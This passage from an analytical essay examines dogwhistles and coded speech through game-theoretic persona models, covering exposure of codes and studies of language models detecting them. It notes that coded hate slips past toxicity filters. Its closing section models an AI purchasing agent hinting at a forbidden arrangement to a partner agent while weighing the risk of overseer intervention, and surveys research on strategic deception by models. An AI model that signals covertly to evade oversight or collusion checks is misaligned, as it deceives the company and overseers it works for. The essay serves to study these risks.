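| Dogwhistle | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.24 | −0.21 | +0.03 |
| Neutral phrase | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.03 | −0.105 | −0.075 |

The dogwhistle is the best choice because, compared with an open statement, it gets most of the approval from savvy listeners and a tenth of the disapproval from naive ones.

If the neutral phrase leaves prior beliefs unchanged, those priors are 10 per cent for savvy listeners and 5 per cent for naive ones. By Bayes' rule, savvy listeners must then think that people with the hidden persona use the dogwhistle 36 times as often as other people do to reach 80 per cent. Naive listeners reach 10 per cent if they think such people use it about twice as often.

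With these beliefs and values, the dogwhistle is the speaker's best option when savvy listeners make up between about 18 and 93 per cent of the audience. Below that range the neutral phrase is better for him, and above it speaking openly is better. The veiled bribe is similar, since it too is best only when neither kind of hearer is too common. But the veiled bribe protects the driver because an honest officer needs more certainty before he acts, whereas the dogwhistle protects the politician because naive listeners don't recognise the phrase.

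Small changes in the audience would also remove his advantage. If naive listeners' belief in the persona after the dogwhistle rose from 10 to more than 15 per cent, the neutral phrase would be better. Listeners who know the code and dislike the persona are a greater risk to him. If some of the naive listeners became opponents of this kind, with the same beliefs as the savvy supporters but valuing the persona at −3, the neutral phrase would be better once these opponents made up just over 5 per cent of the audience.

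A speaker who cares enough about being recognised may do better to speak openly. If he puts a value of 1 on each listener recognising his persona, the dogwhistle scores 0.34 and the open statement −0.80. If he puts the value above about 2.7, the open statement scores higher, despite the disapproval it brings.

### Identifying and enriching dogwhistles

McCready describes an identifying dogwhistle as one that gives everyone the same message while showing part of the audience who the speaker is. In 2016, for example, Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, answered questions on Reddit about vaccines and homeopathy. She said that vaccines work, but objected to tests by agencies tied to "big pharma". People online accused her of opposing vaccines, because opponents of vaccination often use that phrase.

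In the model, "big pharma" signals opposition both to vaccines and to large corporations. It is compatible with any persona that has at least one of these attitudes, so a listener could also take Stein to be someone who supports vaccines and dislikes corporations. The listener's conclusion depends on how common she thinks each persona is and how often people with that persona say "big pharma".

McCready puts George W. Bush's "wonder-working power" in the same category, as a phrase that only identified him as an evangelical. This is harder to reconcile with the accounts of Christians who told Jennifer Saul that the phrase meant the power of Christ.

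An enriching dogwhistle also adds to what the speaker says. Everyone understands "inner cities" to mean certain parts of cities, but listeners who recognise Ryan's persona take him to mean African American neighbourhoods. They first identify the persona, then use it to work out the content. If a listener is 80 per cent sure of the persona, and 90 per cent sure that someone with that persona would mean Black neighbourhoods, she should be at least 72 per cent sure of the enriched meaning.

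To represent this, the model adds a reward for conveying the right content:

U(*m*, *L*) = δ × (social score) + γ × (expected value of the content recovered)

The weights δ and γ set how much each part matters. A speaker with δ at zero cares only about conveying information, while with γ at zero only personas count, which McCready calls "post-truth". McCready uses this to explain why voters might trust a politician they know to be unreliable. If they mainly want someone who will pursue their interests, a shared persona may be better evidence of that than a record of accurate statements. McCready therefore suggests that critics will achieve more by showing that the persona is insincere than by correcting false claims.

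### How much of the code is convention

Henderson and McCready try to explain why a speaker can deny a dogwhistle even though its effect depends on particular words. McCready argues against Stanley's view that the hidden message is part of the conventional meaning. Someone can know what "welfare" means without having heard of the stereotypes associated with it, whereas nobody fully understands an ethnic slur without knowing that it is derogatory. McCready also rejects the idea that the savvy audience has its own dialect in which the word means something else, reasoning that its members would then use the dogwhistle among themselves, where they have no need of one.

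This last step is hasty, because people often use their group's vocabulary even when no outsider is listening. Evangelicals, for example, sing about "wonder-working power" in church. The comparison with slurs is stronger, because it depends only on what a competent speaker has to know.

McCready also rejects the explanation that listeners recover a dogwhistle as an ordinary Gricean implicature. When Bush condemned the *Dred Scott* decision, listeners who didn't know the code found the remark irrelevant, so they should have been the ones searching for a hidden meaning. Opponents of abortion didn't need to search, because the case comes up regularly in their discussions. Irrelevance alone therefore cannot explain who understands the message. But a defender of Grice could reply that both groups noticed something odd and only one knew enough to make sense of it. This would explain why the remark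 puzzled so many viewers.

In Khoo's account, listeners infer the message from what the words refer to and their own beliefs. McCready objects that "downtown neighborhoods" does not work as a dogwhistle the way "inner city" does, and that "assistance to the poor" does not work like "welfare". The persona model can explain the difference because different kinds of people use these phrases. But "downtown" and "inner city" often refer to different places, so the first pair is a poor test of whether wording matters when the reference stays the same.

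### Uncertainty about how the speaker uses words

Dénigot and Burnett (2020), in *Dogwhistles as Identity-based Interpretative Variation*, criticise a later version of Henderson and McCready's model. Under that version's rule for "inner city", a listener who believes that inner-city neighbourhoods are African American normally takes a speaker with a certain persona to mean African American neighbourhoods. Every dogwhistle would need its own rule. The rule also does not easily account for savvy opponents, who can detect the message without holding the belief.

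Their alternative makes the listener unsure how the speaker uses words. An interpretation function assigns a literal meaning to every expression, and people with different personas tend to use different functions. The listener works out how likely each function is from her beliefs about the speaker:

P(function) = Σ Pr(π) × P(function | π)

She then averages over the functions to decide what a message literally conveys, and the rest of her reasoning is close to ordinary RSA.

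Suppose Ryan is either a racial conservative, who would mean "inner cities" racially 90 per cent of the time, or another kind of politician, who would do so 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a conservative voter puts the chance that he is a racial conservative at 70 per cent, and a moderate voter puts it at 10 per cent. For simplicity, each function makes the remark either definitely about race or definitely not.

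| | Conservative voter | Moderate voter |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Ryan is a racial conservative | 70% | 10% |
| Chance that "inner cities" is about race | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% |

Dénigot and Burnett call a speaker duplicitous if he wants these two voters to interpret his message differently. He scores a message by adding the logarithms of its chances of succeeding with each voter, then subtracting any penalty for using it. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances. For "inner cities", the product is 0.66 × 0.82, or about 0.54. If "city centers" can never be about race and "African-American neighborhoods" always is, both products are zero, because each message is certain to fail with one of the voters.

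Multiplying the chances makes a message useless if it fails completely with one listener, however well it works with the other, whereas McCready's sum of approval lets a large gain from one group compensate for a loss from another. Multiplying also ignores how many voters of each kind there are. A politician trying to win an election would care about those numbers, so McCready's sum seems to describe his aims better.

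Dénigot and Burnett do more to explain a savvy opponent such as Barbara Lee, who accused Ryan of making a racial attack. In their model, she knows that the audience is mixed and that the speaker may want to exploit this. She infers from his words the pair of interpretations he probably wanted. She needs to know how other people interpret the phrase, but she doesn't have to share their beliefs. Henderson and McCready could borrow this idea by letting their rule apply when a listener thinks that *others* hold the belief.

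Dénigot and Burnett aim to derive results like Henderson and McCready's rule from general principles, but someone still has to specify, for each dogwhistle, which people use it in which way. Their model also comes close to treating "inner city" as ambiguous, an idea they reject with an example from Khoo. A "funny man who is not humorous" makes sense because "funny" can also mean strange, but an "inner-city pastor" who lives and works in the suburbs does not. The model can avoid this problem if the racial interpretation only narrows the ordinary one, because both interpretations would then place the pastor in the inner city.

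### Shared patterns of inference

Ellen Breitholtz and Robin Cooper (2021), in *Dogwhistles as Inferences in Interaction*, explain how dogwhistles work by the arguments listeners use to connect one statement with another. Most everyday arguments leave something out. For example, "The museum will be shut, because it's Monday" makes sense only to someone who can supply the idea that museums close on Mondays. Breitholtz and Cooper use the classical term *topos* for such a pattern of inference, which members of a community can draw on without stating it.

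Listeners with different patterns available can therefore get different messages from the same remark. One listener hearing Ryan may link "inner cities" with unemployment and stop there. Another may also have a pattern that links inner cities with Black residents, and another that blames a group's culture for its poverty. She hears an argument about Black culture, although Ryan never stated that argument and can deny having made it.

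This explanation resembles Khoo's, except that Khoo's listener draws the conclusion because she believes that most inner-city families are Black. Here, a listener can know a pattern of inference without accepting it, so an opponent of Ryan's can recognise the racial argument as one that other people would make.

The accounts agree that some part of a dogwhistle depends on convention, but place it differently:

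| Account | What a community has to share | What the listener works out |
|---|---|---|
| Burnett | Associations between variants and properties | The speaker's persona |
| McCready | An association between the phrase and a persona and, for enriching dogwhistles, the added content | The persona, then any added content |
| Dénigot and Burnett | How people with each persona use the phrase | The persona and which use applies |
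| Breitholtz and Cooper | Patterns of inference | Which patterns the remark calls on |

Testing a newly coined phrase for a largely Black area, which could separate Khoo's theory from Quaranto's, would also help separate the persona models from Breitholtz and Cooper's account. The persona models would predict little effect, since listeners have not learned who uses the phrase. On Breitholtz and Cooper's account, the phrase could have an effect immediately, through patterns of inference about the place itself. But if those patterns depend on particular words, this account would also predict little effect, so it needs to specify in advance whether they do.

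### When the speaker's persona is beside the point

Quaranto questions the comparison between dogwhistles and accents because an accent conveys information about the speaker, whereas a dogwhistle, like ordinary descriptive meaning, presents the world in a certain way. For example, "inner city" affects how listeners think of the families who live there. Henderson and McCready can reply that enriching dogwhistles do change the content, but in their model listeners still have to recognise the speaker's persona before they get the extra message.

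Ismail White's experiment on food stamps suggests that a phrase can influence listeners without their inferring the speaker's persona. "Inner city" primed white participants' racial attitudes even though the politician quoted was a Democrat defending the programme. These participants are unlikely to have concluded that he shared their prejudices. White did not ask them about the politician's persona, but it seems simpler to explain the effect by how the phrase presented the families it described. Appeals like the Willie Horton advertisement raise a similar difficulty. On Saul's account, the advertisement influenced voters who noticed no racial message, but a persona model requires those voters to have inferred something about the speaker, at least unconsciously.

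Davis and Winterstein also object to the assumption that every variant is available to every speaker. Someone who asks "Whom is coming to the party?" may hope to sound educated, but listeners who know the grammar of "whom" will conclude that he hasn't learned it. Davis and Winterstein call this an honest failure, because the mistake reveals something true that the speaker didn't mean to show. In Burnett's basic game, "whom" would instead make him seem more educated.

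In Davis and Winterstein's revised model, listeners infer whether the speaker belongs to the group that has mastered a way of speaking, partly from whether he used the form correctly. The prior probability that he belongs is 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the cost of learning the form. Suppose a politician tries a dogwhistle aimed at evangelicals, and *c* is 4. Evangelicals initially give him a 20 per cent chance of being one of them. He then misquotes a hymn in a way that 1 per cent of evangelicals and 20 per cent of outsiders would. Their estimate falls to about 1 per cent, so he would have done better not to try. The starting figure is arbitrary because Davis and Winterstein give no scale for measuring the cost, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on it.

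### Cooperation and intention

The linguist Eric Acton, who has worked with Burnett on refining the games, objects that the games assume cooperation and intention. In the simplest game, speaker and listener both succeed when the listener identifies the persona the speaker chose to project. But people reveal much through their speech that they neither choose nor want to reveal. Davis and Winterstein cite Acton's example of an American whose accent shows where he comes from, even though he isn't trying to convey it.

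Burnett addressed part of this objection in 2017, before Acton published it. She wrote that most choices in her model need not be conscious or intentional, and pointed out that researchers use similar models for vision and memory. She also noted that the listener doesn't have to wish the speaker well, because the listener is only trying to get as much information as possible from his words. These points answer the charge that the model requires deliberate calculation and goodwill, but they don't explain the accent, because even an unconscious choice in the model serves the persona that the speaker wants.

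Later work relaxes the assumption of cooperation, but the speaker still has a goal. McCready's speaker wants part of the audience to remain uninformed, and Dénigot and Burnett's duplicitous speaker wants two listeners to believe different things. The listener's half of these models depends less on the speaker's goal, because the listener only needs to know how often different kinds of people use a phrase. Readers who knew what kinds of people usually say "big pharma" could have inferred that Stein opposed vaccines, whether or not she meant to signal it. The speaker's half explains why a politician would choose the phrase on purpose, so it can't explain accidental dogwhistles.

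The numerical tests so far have applied Burnett's games to pronunciation and word choice. McCready supports the dogwhistle model with quotations from Bush, Stein and Ryan, and Dénigot and Burnett illustrate theirs with Ryan's remark. Bethany Albertson's experiment on religious appeals comes closest to testing McCready's main prediction, because the coded appeal persuaded religious listeners without putting off the others. But she measured persuasion, which doesn't show that listeners were responding to the speaker's persona.

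Researchers could test McCready's formula directly by asking participants how likely the speaker was to be an evangelical and how much they would like an evangelical politician. They could then use the formula to predict each participant's support for the speaker after an open, coded or neutral appeal. If the coded appeal also changed support among participants whose beliefs about the speaker had stayed the same, something other than his persona would have to explain the change.

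## How coded language is exposed and replaced

A dogwhistle depends on part of the audience not recognising it, but each use gives those listeners another chance to work it out. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* (Sayeed, Breitholtz and colleagues, 2024) outlines an idealised life cycle in which a phrase gains a second meaning within a group and spreads among people who share the group's views. Outsiders then learn to decode it, and denials stop being plausible. After that, speakers can drop the phrase, replace it or say openly what it used to hide.

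Sayeed and colleagues describe how useful a dogwhistle is by its sensitivity and specificity, terms that doctors use for medical tests. A dogwhistle is sensitive if most of the intended audience gets the message, and specific if few other people do. A new code is specific but not very sensitive, because hardly anyone knows it. As it spreads, more supporters and more opponents understand it, so it becomes more sensitive but less specific.

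### From advertisement to accusation

Willie Horton's name went through most of this cycle within a few years. George H. W. Bush's advertisement with Horton's face appeared in 1988, and Jesse Jackson called it racist that October. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) tracks the name in congressional speeches and uses voting records to measure how liberal or conservative each speaker was. In 1988, the speakers who mentioned Horton were extremely conservative on average. The average then quickly became more liberal, and Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the name had stopped working as a dogwhistle. Liberals had probably begun to cite the advertisement as an example of racist campaigning, although the figures don't separate such mentions from coded ones.

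Most of the racial terms in the study instead became more closely associated with conservative speakers, including "property rights" from the 1960s and "welfare reform" from the 1990s. These terms probably lasted longer partly because politicians have far more innocent reasons to mention property rights than to mention Willie Horton, a convicted murderer.

In a 1981 interview that Saul quotes, Lee Atwater, who later managed Bush's 1988 campaign, described how one code replaces another. He said that a politician could use a racial slur in 1954, but that by 1968 it would backfire, so he would talk about "forced busing" and "states' rights" instead, and later about cutting taxes. Each replacement was more abstract and easier to defend than the last. Atwater suggested that if the code had become so abstract, race itself was fading from politics. But speakers can also make a code more abstract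 so that it is easier to deny, and his account doesn't show which was happening.

### What exposure costs the speaker

In the numerical example of McCready's model, savvy listeners make up 30 per cent of the audience and value the hidden persona at +1, while naive listeners make up 70 per cent and value it at −3. If *s* and *r* are the two groups' beliefs that the speaker has this persona, his expected utility is:

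U = 0.3*s* − 2.1*r*

The following invented figures take a code through its life. The neutral phrase scores −0.075 throughout.

| Stage | Savvy listeners' belief | Naive listeners' belief | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.036 |
| Established | 0.8 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| Partly exposed | 0.8 | 0.15 | −0.075 |
| Widely decoded | 0.8 | 0.50 | −0.81 |
| Beyond doubt | 0.8 | 1.00 | −1.86 |

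The dogwhistle loses its advantage at the 15 per cent threshold found earlier. When naive listeners think there is a 50 per cent chance that the speaker has the hidden persona, the dogwhistle harms the speaker more than ten times as much as the neutral phrase does.

The first row shows why replacements can appear quickly. When naive listeners' belief is 0.06, a new code beats the neutral phrase once savvy listeners' belief exceeds 0.17. A speaker whose code has been exposed can therefore switch to a new one before most of his supporters understand it.

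In the last row, an open statement would score −1.80, slightly better than the dogwhistle, because savvy listeners would be certain of its message. The neutral phrase would still score far better than either. But if naive listeners' disapproval fell from −3 to −0.2 and they were 90 per cent sure of the dogwhistle's message, the open statement would score 0.16, the dogwhistle 0.11 and the neutral phrase 0.02. Speaking openly would then be the best choice, because listeners would have learned the code and largely stopped minding what it means.

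### Vigilance and false alarms

In McCready's account, a dogwhistle's opponents have two defences. They can be vigilant, watching for phrases that might signal the hidden persona, and they can unmask a speaker by telling others what his phrase signals. In the model, a naive listener starts out 5 per cent confident that the speaker has the persona. Her confidence rises to 15 per cent, enough to spoil the dogwhistle, if she comes to think that people with this persona use the phrase about 3.4 times as often as other people.

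Savvy listeners in the example put that ratio at 36. If unmasking taught naive listeners the same figure, their belief that the speaker has the persona would rise only to about 65 per cent, because they began by thinking it less likely than savvy listeners did. If these beliefs are accurate, someone who knows the code perfectly and accuses everyone who uses it will be wrong about roughly one speaker in three.

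Oxford University Press (2024) gives the example of a dating app user wearing a sweatshirt with "88" on it. Neo-Nazis use the number for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but it could also be the wearer's graduation year. Context can settle such doubts. Austrian Nazis post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite food, on his birthday, and an Austrian policeman received a prison sentence for doing so. The same picture would not be evidence of Nazi sympathies on most other days.

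False alarms also affect who keeps using a phrase. Suppose that innocent speakers, afraid of being accused, use it half as often. The ratio doubles from 36 to 72, and an informed listener's belief rises from 65 to 79 per cent. Innocent speakers gave the others cover, just as innocent drivers do for those who hint at bribes, so when they abandon the phrase, it becomes stronger evidence against anyone who still uses it. The innocent speakers also lose a useful expression.

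### Glossaries and filters

A public list of codes can expose many speakers at once. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dogwhistles, mostly from the United States, with more than 1,000 variants. They collected the terms from academic work, news reports, blogs and community wikis, and recorded a hidden meaning, a persona, a source and an example for each.

Some entries are open to dispute. The glossary lists "sex-based rights" as transphobic code, citing a blog post for the hidden meaning and a tweet by J. K. Rowling as an example. Critics may object to the supposedly hidden message, that transgender rights threaten women's rights, but people who use the phrase often argue this openly.

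Mendelsohn and colleagues also used the glossary to test GPT-3, an early large language model. When they asked only what a term meant, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning 8.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 54.3 per cent when they defined dogwhistles in the prompt and asked what the term "secretly" meant. GPT-3 did better on terms from formal politics (56.0 per cent across all prompts) than on internet slang (29.4 per cent). Every term tested came from the glossary, so the results don't show how often GPT-3 would have invented a secret meaning for an innocent phrase.

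Dogwhistles can help hateful text evade automatic filters. Mendelsohn and colleagues took hateful sentences that named a group, such as Jewish people, and replaced the name with a dogwhistle such as "cosmopolitan". Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic language, rated the altered sentences far less toxic.

In "Operation Google", white supremacists on the message board 4chan tried to avoid such filters by replacing slurs with the names of technology companies. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe, in *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, describe extremist TikTok accounts that use emojis, numbers and symbols to get past moderators. Nobody could work out what an arbitrary substitute means from the word alone, so insiders have to teach it to each other. Once a filter blocks that word, they can teach each other a new one just as easily.

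A moderator cannot tell from a glossary whether a particular use of a term is coded. "Soy" usually means the bean, but some people use it to mock liberal men as effeminate. For *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit and the Congressional Record for the glossary's terms and found more than seven million passages. To pick out the coded ones, they gave a language model a term, its hidden meaning and ten passages containing the term. They repeated each request and discarded answers that changed. This produced 16,550 passages that they considered coded with high confidence.

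They also compared language models with online crowd workers on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dogwhistle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models were given a few worked examples first.

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a dogwhistle is present | 66.8 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Identify it | 49.0 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| Define it | 47.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

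The models' flags would be much less reliable on an ordinary website, where coded posts are rare, than these scores suggest. If one post in 100 is coded and a model correctly judges 87 per cent of both coded and innocent posts, only about 6 per cent of the posts it flags will be coded. The scores also come from models from 2024 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

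### Finding codes that nobody has listed

Later studies tested whether software can discover new codes. They report precision, the share of flagged items that are real cases, and recall, the share of real cases that the software finds. An F-score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave several systems a fifth of the known dogwhistles in a collection of posts and tested how many of the others the systems could find. They reported F-scores below 5 per cent for existing methods, although their table lists one method at 5.9 per cent on a set of Reddit posts that all contained dogwhistles. On a more realistic sample of Twitter posts, the best version of that method found 1.5 per cent of the remaining dogwhistles, and 97 per cent of its suggestions were wrong.

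Sasse and colleagues' system, EarShot, looks for posts similar in meaning to those with known dogwhistles, then uses a language model or a keyword program to pick out suspicious phrases. This raised F-scores by between 2 and 20 percentage points. They chose small, freely available models, so larger ones might do better. But the "new" dogwhistles were already in published lists, which the language models could have seen in training, so newly invented ones would be harder to find.

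de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied the vocabulary of two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynistic Incels. Experts on these groups judged 3,050 candidate words from each. They asked whether seeing someone use the word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the person belonged to the community. Listeners in the persona models ask essentially the same question about a speaker. The experts accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

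The best language model reproduced these judgements with F-scores of 80.0 per cent for Incels and 64.4 per cent for Stormfront. Showing models examples of a word in use generally helped them recognise more of the group's vocabulary, but also led them to flag more ordinary words, a trade-off that vigilant people face too.

Examples helped much more when a model had to define a word that experts had already identified as coded. For terms from the Incels forum, 44.7 per cent of its definitions were correct without any context, compared with 90.3 per cent when it saw ten posts. The model could still make serious mistakes, and once translated "roping", the forum's word for suicide, as forming romantic relationships. These results suggest that software can often explain a code once someone points it out, but has more difficulty noticing the code in the first place.

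*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (January 2026), a study of Chinese online reviews, found the same trade-off between missed codes and false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 struck the best balance. These codes concern matters such as bad food, so the study is only indirect evidence about political dogwhistles, but it does show that more recent models still had this difficulty.

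### Following codes between Swedish forums

Researchers who cannot recognise a new code immediately may still be able to predict where it will appear next. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025) tracked three Swedish expressions from 2010 to 2024 on Flashback, a discussion forum with a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent, and Familjeliv ("Family life"), a forum mainly about parenting and everyday matters.

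One expression was *berika*, "enrich". Supporters of multiculturalism said that immigrants enriched Sweden, and opponents began to use the word ironically for crimes by immigrants. An earlier study by Mathilda Åkerlund tracked the related term "culture enricher" across Swedish websites over two decades and found that Flashback helped spread it from the far right into the mainstream. The other two were *återvandring*, "re-migration", which can be code for deportation, and *globalist*, whose hidden meanings include an antisemitic one.

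To measure how strongly each forum associated a word with its hidden meaning, Boholm and colleagues began with a survey. Swedish participants had replaced the word in a sentence with others that kept the meaning. Some gave the ordinary meaning of "re-migration" and others wrote something like "deportation". A language model then converted the coded replacements, and the forum's sentences from each quarter, into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. If θ is the angle in degrees between the average vectors, the word's intensity is:

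Intensity = 1 − θ/180

This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. When a word's intensity rises, the word is appearing in contexts more like those of its hidden meaning.

For "enrich" and "re-migration", changes in intensity on Flashback helped predict changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later, but not the reverse. This fits the idea that codes spread from more radical communities to less radical ones, but both forums may have been reacting to the same events, with Familjeliv slower to respond. The measure also can't distinguish using a code from explaining it, since a post warning that "re-migration" means deportation would raise the word's intensity.

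"Globalist" did not follow the pattern clearly. Boholm and colleagues suggest that Familjeliv's members may already have been avoiding the word because they associated it with antisemitic conspiracy theories. If so, it had reached the last part of its life cycle there while Flashback's members were still using it freely. The data are too thin to confirm this, because the word appeared on Familjeliv only 122 times in the whole period and the researchers had to fill in values for the quarters in which it did not appear.

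### Whether exposure weakens a dogwhistle

Saul argues for exposing dogwhistles because they manipulate people in ways those people would resist if they noticed. In *Politics and the evolution of the dogwhistle*, she and Ray Drainville call for "inoculating the public", since new technology keeps producing new forms of code. The best evidence for this approach comes from 1988, when the link between racial resentment and support for Bush began to weaken after Jackson's accusation. But that was a single campaign, and other events that October could have contributed.

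Experiments by Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek provide evidence against the idea that exposing a coded racial message weakens its effect. Many people in them recognised hostile racial content and were not disturbed by it, so telling them that a phrase is racist would give them no reason to reject it. However, the experiments did not test exposure directly. Researchers would have to show people the same coded message with and without an explanation of the code, then see whether racial attitudes had less influence on those who read the explanation.

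The effect of exposure should also depend on the kind of dogwhistle. Once exposed, a covert appeal like the Horton advertisement could lose its influence on the voters it was aimed at, if they are ashamed of a racial motive. Evangelicals already understood Bush's "wonder-working power", so exposing that phrase could only inform everyone else. Bush might lose some secular votes as a result, but his appeal to evangelicals would not weaken.

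Exposure can also spread the message, as it did when journalists replayed the Horton advertisement. An explanation that reproduces a code teaches it to potential supporters who didn't know it. In the example, raising savvy listeners' belief from 0.8 to 1 would add only 0.06 to the speaker's utility, and a rise of 0.03 in naive listeners' belief would cancel that gain. Publicity therefore hurts the speaker on balance if the people it reaches disapprove as strongly as the example assumes.

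A politician may stop using code if voters don't object to the open message. In August 2019, The Christian Science Monitor's *The power of political dog whistles* reported pundits' claims that many politicians no longer bothered to disguise objectionable beliefs. Tillyris (2023), in *Dog whistling and democracy*, argues that dogwhistling may be a "lesser vice" than complete candour, and that the messy conditions of democratic politics often make it necessary. A politician who still uses code at least accepts that he can't say certain things openly. But voters can argue with an open statement more easily than with one whose author denies making it.

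### Figleaves

A speaker can also make an open statement and add an excuse for it. Saul calls this a racial figleaf, because it barely covers something people aren't supposed to show. When Donald Trump announced his candidacy in 2015, he said that Mexican immigrants were bringing drugs and crime and were rapists, then added, "And some, I assume, are good people." He didn't retract the accusation, but the addition gave supporters a reason to say that he wasn't a racist, since a racist would have condemned all Mexican immigrants.

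A speaker uses a figleaf to change what listeners conclude about him from a message they all hear, whereas a dogwhistle hides the message from some of them. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, treats figleaves and dogwhistles as sources of the same kind of deniability, along with generic stereotypes, which are claims about a group that don't specify how many members they cover. Someone who says that a group "is violent" can answer any counterexample by saying he never meant all of its members.

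In the persona model, a figleaf has to lower naive listeners' belief in the hidden persona after an open statement. If savvy listeners ignore the figleaf, the statement scores 0.30 − 2.1*r*, where *r* is naive listeners' belief. This beats the neutral phrase only if *r* is below 18 per cent, and few excuses would be that convincing. If naive listeners valued the persona at −1 instead of −3, a belief of up to 44 per cent would be low enough, so a weak excuse can work on an audience that only mildly disapproves.

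Saul also worries that accepting the excuse can change listeners' view of what counts as racism. If they still believe that racist remarks are unacceptable but decide that this one wasn't racist, the next speaker can say the same thing with less of an excuse.

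## AI systems as deniable speakers and what inspection changes

Voters cannot directly check whether a politician meant a phrase as code, and an honest police officer cannot directly check whether a driver meant a remark as a bribe. Developers of an AI system have more evidence about what it meant, because many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers can also record a system's internal activity and rerun the system under different conditions. If a hint is deniable because the audience lacks evidence, an AI system's hints should be harder to deny than a person's.

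### The overseer in place of the officer

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, to buy its supplies. The agent would score better on its task if a supplier's agent joined it in an arrangement that the company forbids. It can propose the arrangement openly, hint at it, or do the job as instructed. The bribe model carries over as follows:

| Bribe model | AI system |
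|---|---|
| Corrupt officer | A user or another AI system that would cooperate |
| Honest officer | An overseer, human or automated, who would intervene |
| Ticket | The poorer result of following the rules |
| Price of the bribe | Whatever the agent gives up to its partner |
| Arrest | The overseer stops the agent, retrains it or restricts its access |

These outcomes count as penalties for the agent if training or instructions have made its choices sensitive to them, whether or not it fears being shut down.

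The driver meets one officer, but the agent's partner and its overseer may both read the same message. This is closer to the money game in which a cop watches a schemer recruit an accomplice, and Kaushik and colleagues have tested language models in a version of that game. A hint is then worthwhile when:

gain × chance that the partner cooperates > loss × chance that the overseer intervenes

If the gain is 1, the loss is 10 and the partner takes up the hint 60 per cent of the time, hinting is worthwhile only if the overseer intervenes less than 6 per cent of the time.

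An overseer can also act on much weaker evidence than Lee and Pinker's honest officer, because a company can pause its own software without proving anything to a court. The officer wants to be 99 per cent certain. If stopping real misconduct does nine times as much good as a mistaken pause does harm, the overseer should act once he is 10 per cent certain. If a partner wants to be 80 per cent certain before cooperating, and both understand the message equally well, any hint clear enough for the partner would already have led the overseer to act.

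Overseers of busy systems may still set a higher threshold, because each false alarm interrupts useful work. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a system that sends a million harmless messages a day would set off 10,000 false alarms. The agent's partner may also know things that the overseer doesn't.

### Error as the innocent explanation

A driver who denies offering a bribe has to explain what else he meant, but when an AI system misleads someone, its developer or user can nearly always suggest that it made a mistake. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model could produce this same sentence for any of three reasons. It may lack accurate information and have generated something plausible, training may have rewarded it for agreeing with users, or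 it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves.

Shi and colleagues call only the last case strategic deception. To establish it, an investigator needs evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance that objective, and chose its words on that basis. Ordinary errors make this deception easier to deny, just as innocent drivers make it easier to deny hinting at a bribe. If a system makes 50 mistaken claims for every strategic one, someone who knows only that a claim is false should put the chance that it is strategic at about 2 per cent.

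Hints are even harder to check, because they may contain nothing false. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, related to deception by language models. All 50 tested for false content, and nine tested for omissions. Only three touched on statements that are technically true but mislead through framing or implicature, and none focused on them. Researchers therefore know much less about how often models mislead by implication than about how often they state falsehoods.

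### Whether there is an intention to disown

When the driver denies offering a bribe, he disowns an intention that he had. Whether a language model has such intentions is disputed. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program in which one coin toss determines whether it trades on inside information and another determines whether it discloses any such trade. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. Nothing in the program selected the concealment for its effect on anyone, even though the result looks like deceit.

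Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods. Denying a trade that took place protects the profit, while admitting to a trade that never took place gains nothing. A model that favours only the first is probably responding to the advantage of misleading someone. In experiments on two model families, Shkolnikov found answers that looked deceptive without this mechanism behind them, but also evidence that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

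Shkolnikov argues that even this does not show that the model is an agent with a deceptive purpose of its own. The strategy may have come from its training or instructions, much as a person can read aloud a misleading script that someone else gave them. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by defining outputs as deceptive if they systematically give people false beliefs, whatever produced the outputs.

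An overseer cannot settle what an AI system meant by asking it. In another of Shkolnikov's examples, a user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model answers "7". The model may not have chosen 7 until it was asked, because the question itself changes its state. A denial may likewise be text produced in response to the accusation rather than a record of what led to the hint. Peet argued that an officer learns little from a denial because guilty drivers deny bribes too, but an AI system's denial can be uninformative even if the system has nothing to gain by lying.

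The dispute matters less for some decisions than for others. Camp holds speakers liable for what a reasonable hearer would understand, and a company could apply that standard to its agent's messages without deciding whether the agent intended anything. The company would have to decide that before calling the agent a liar.

### How well language models read evasive speech

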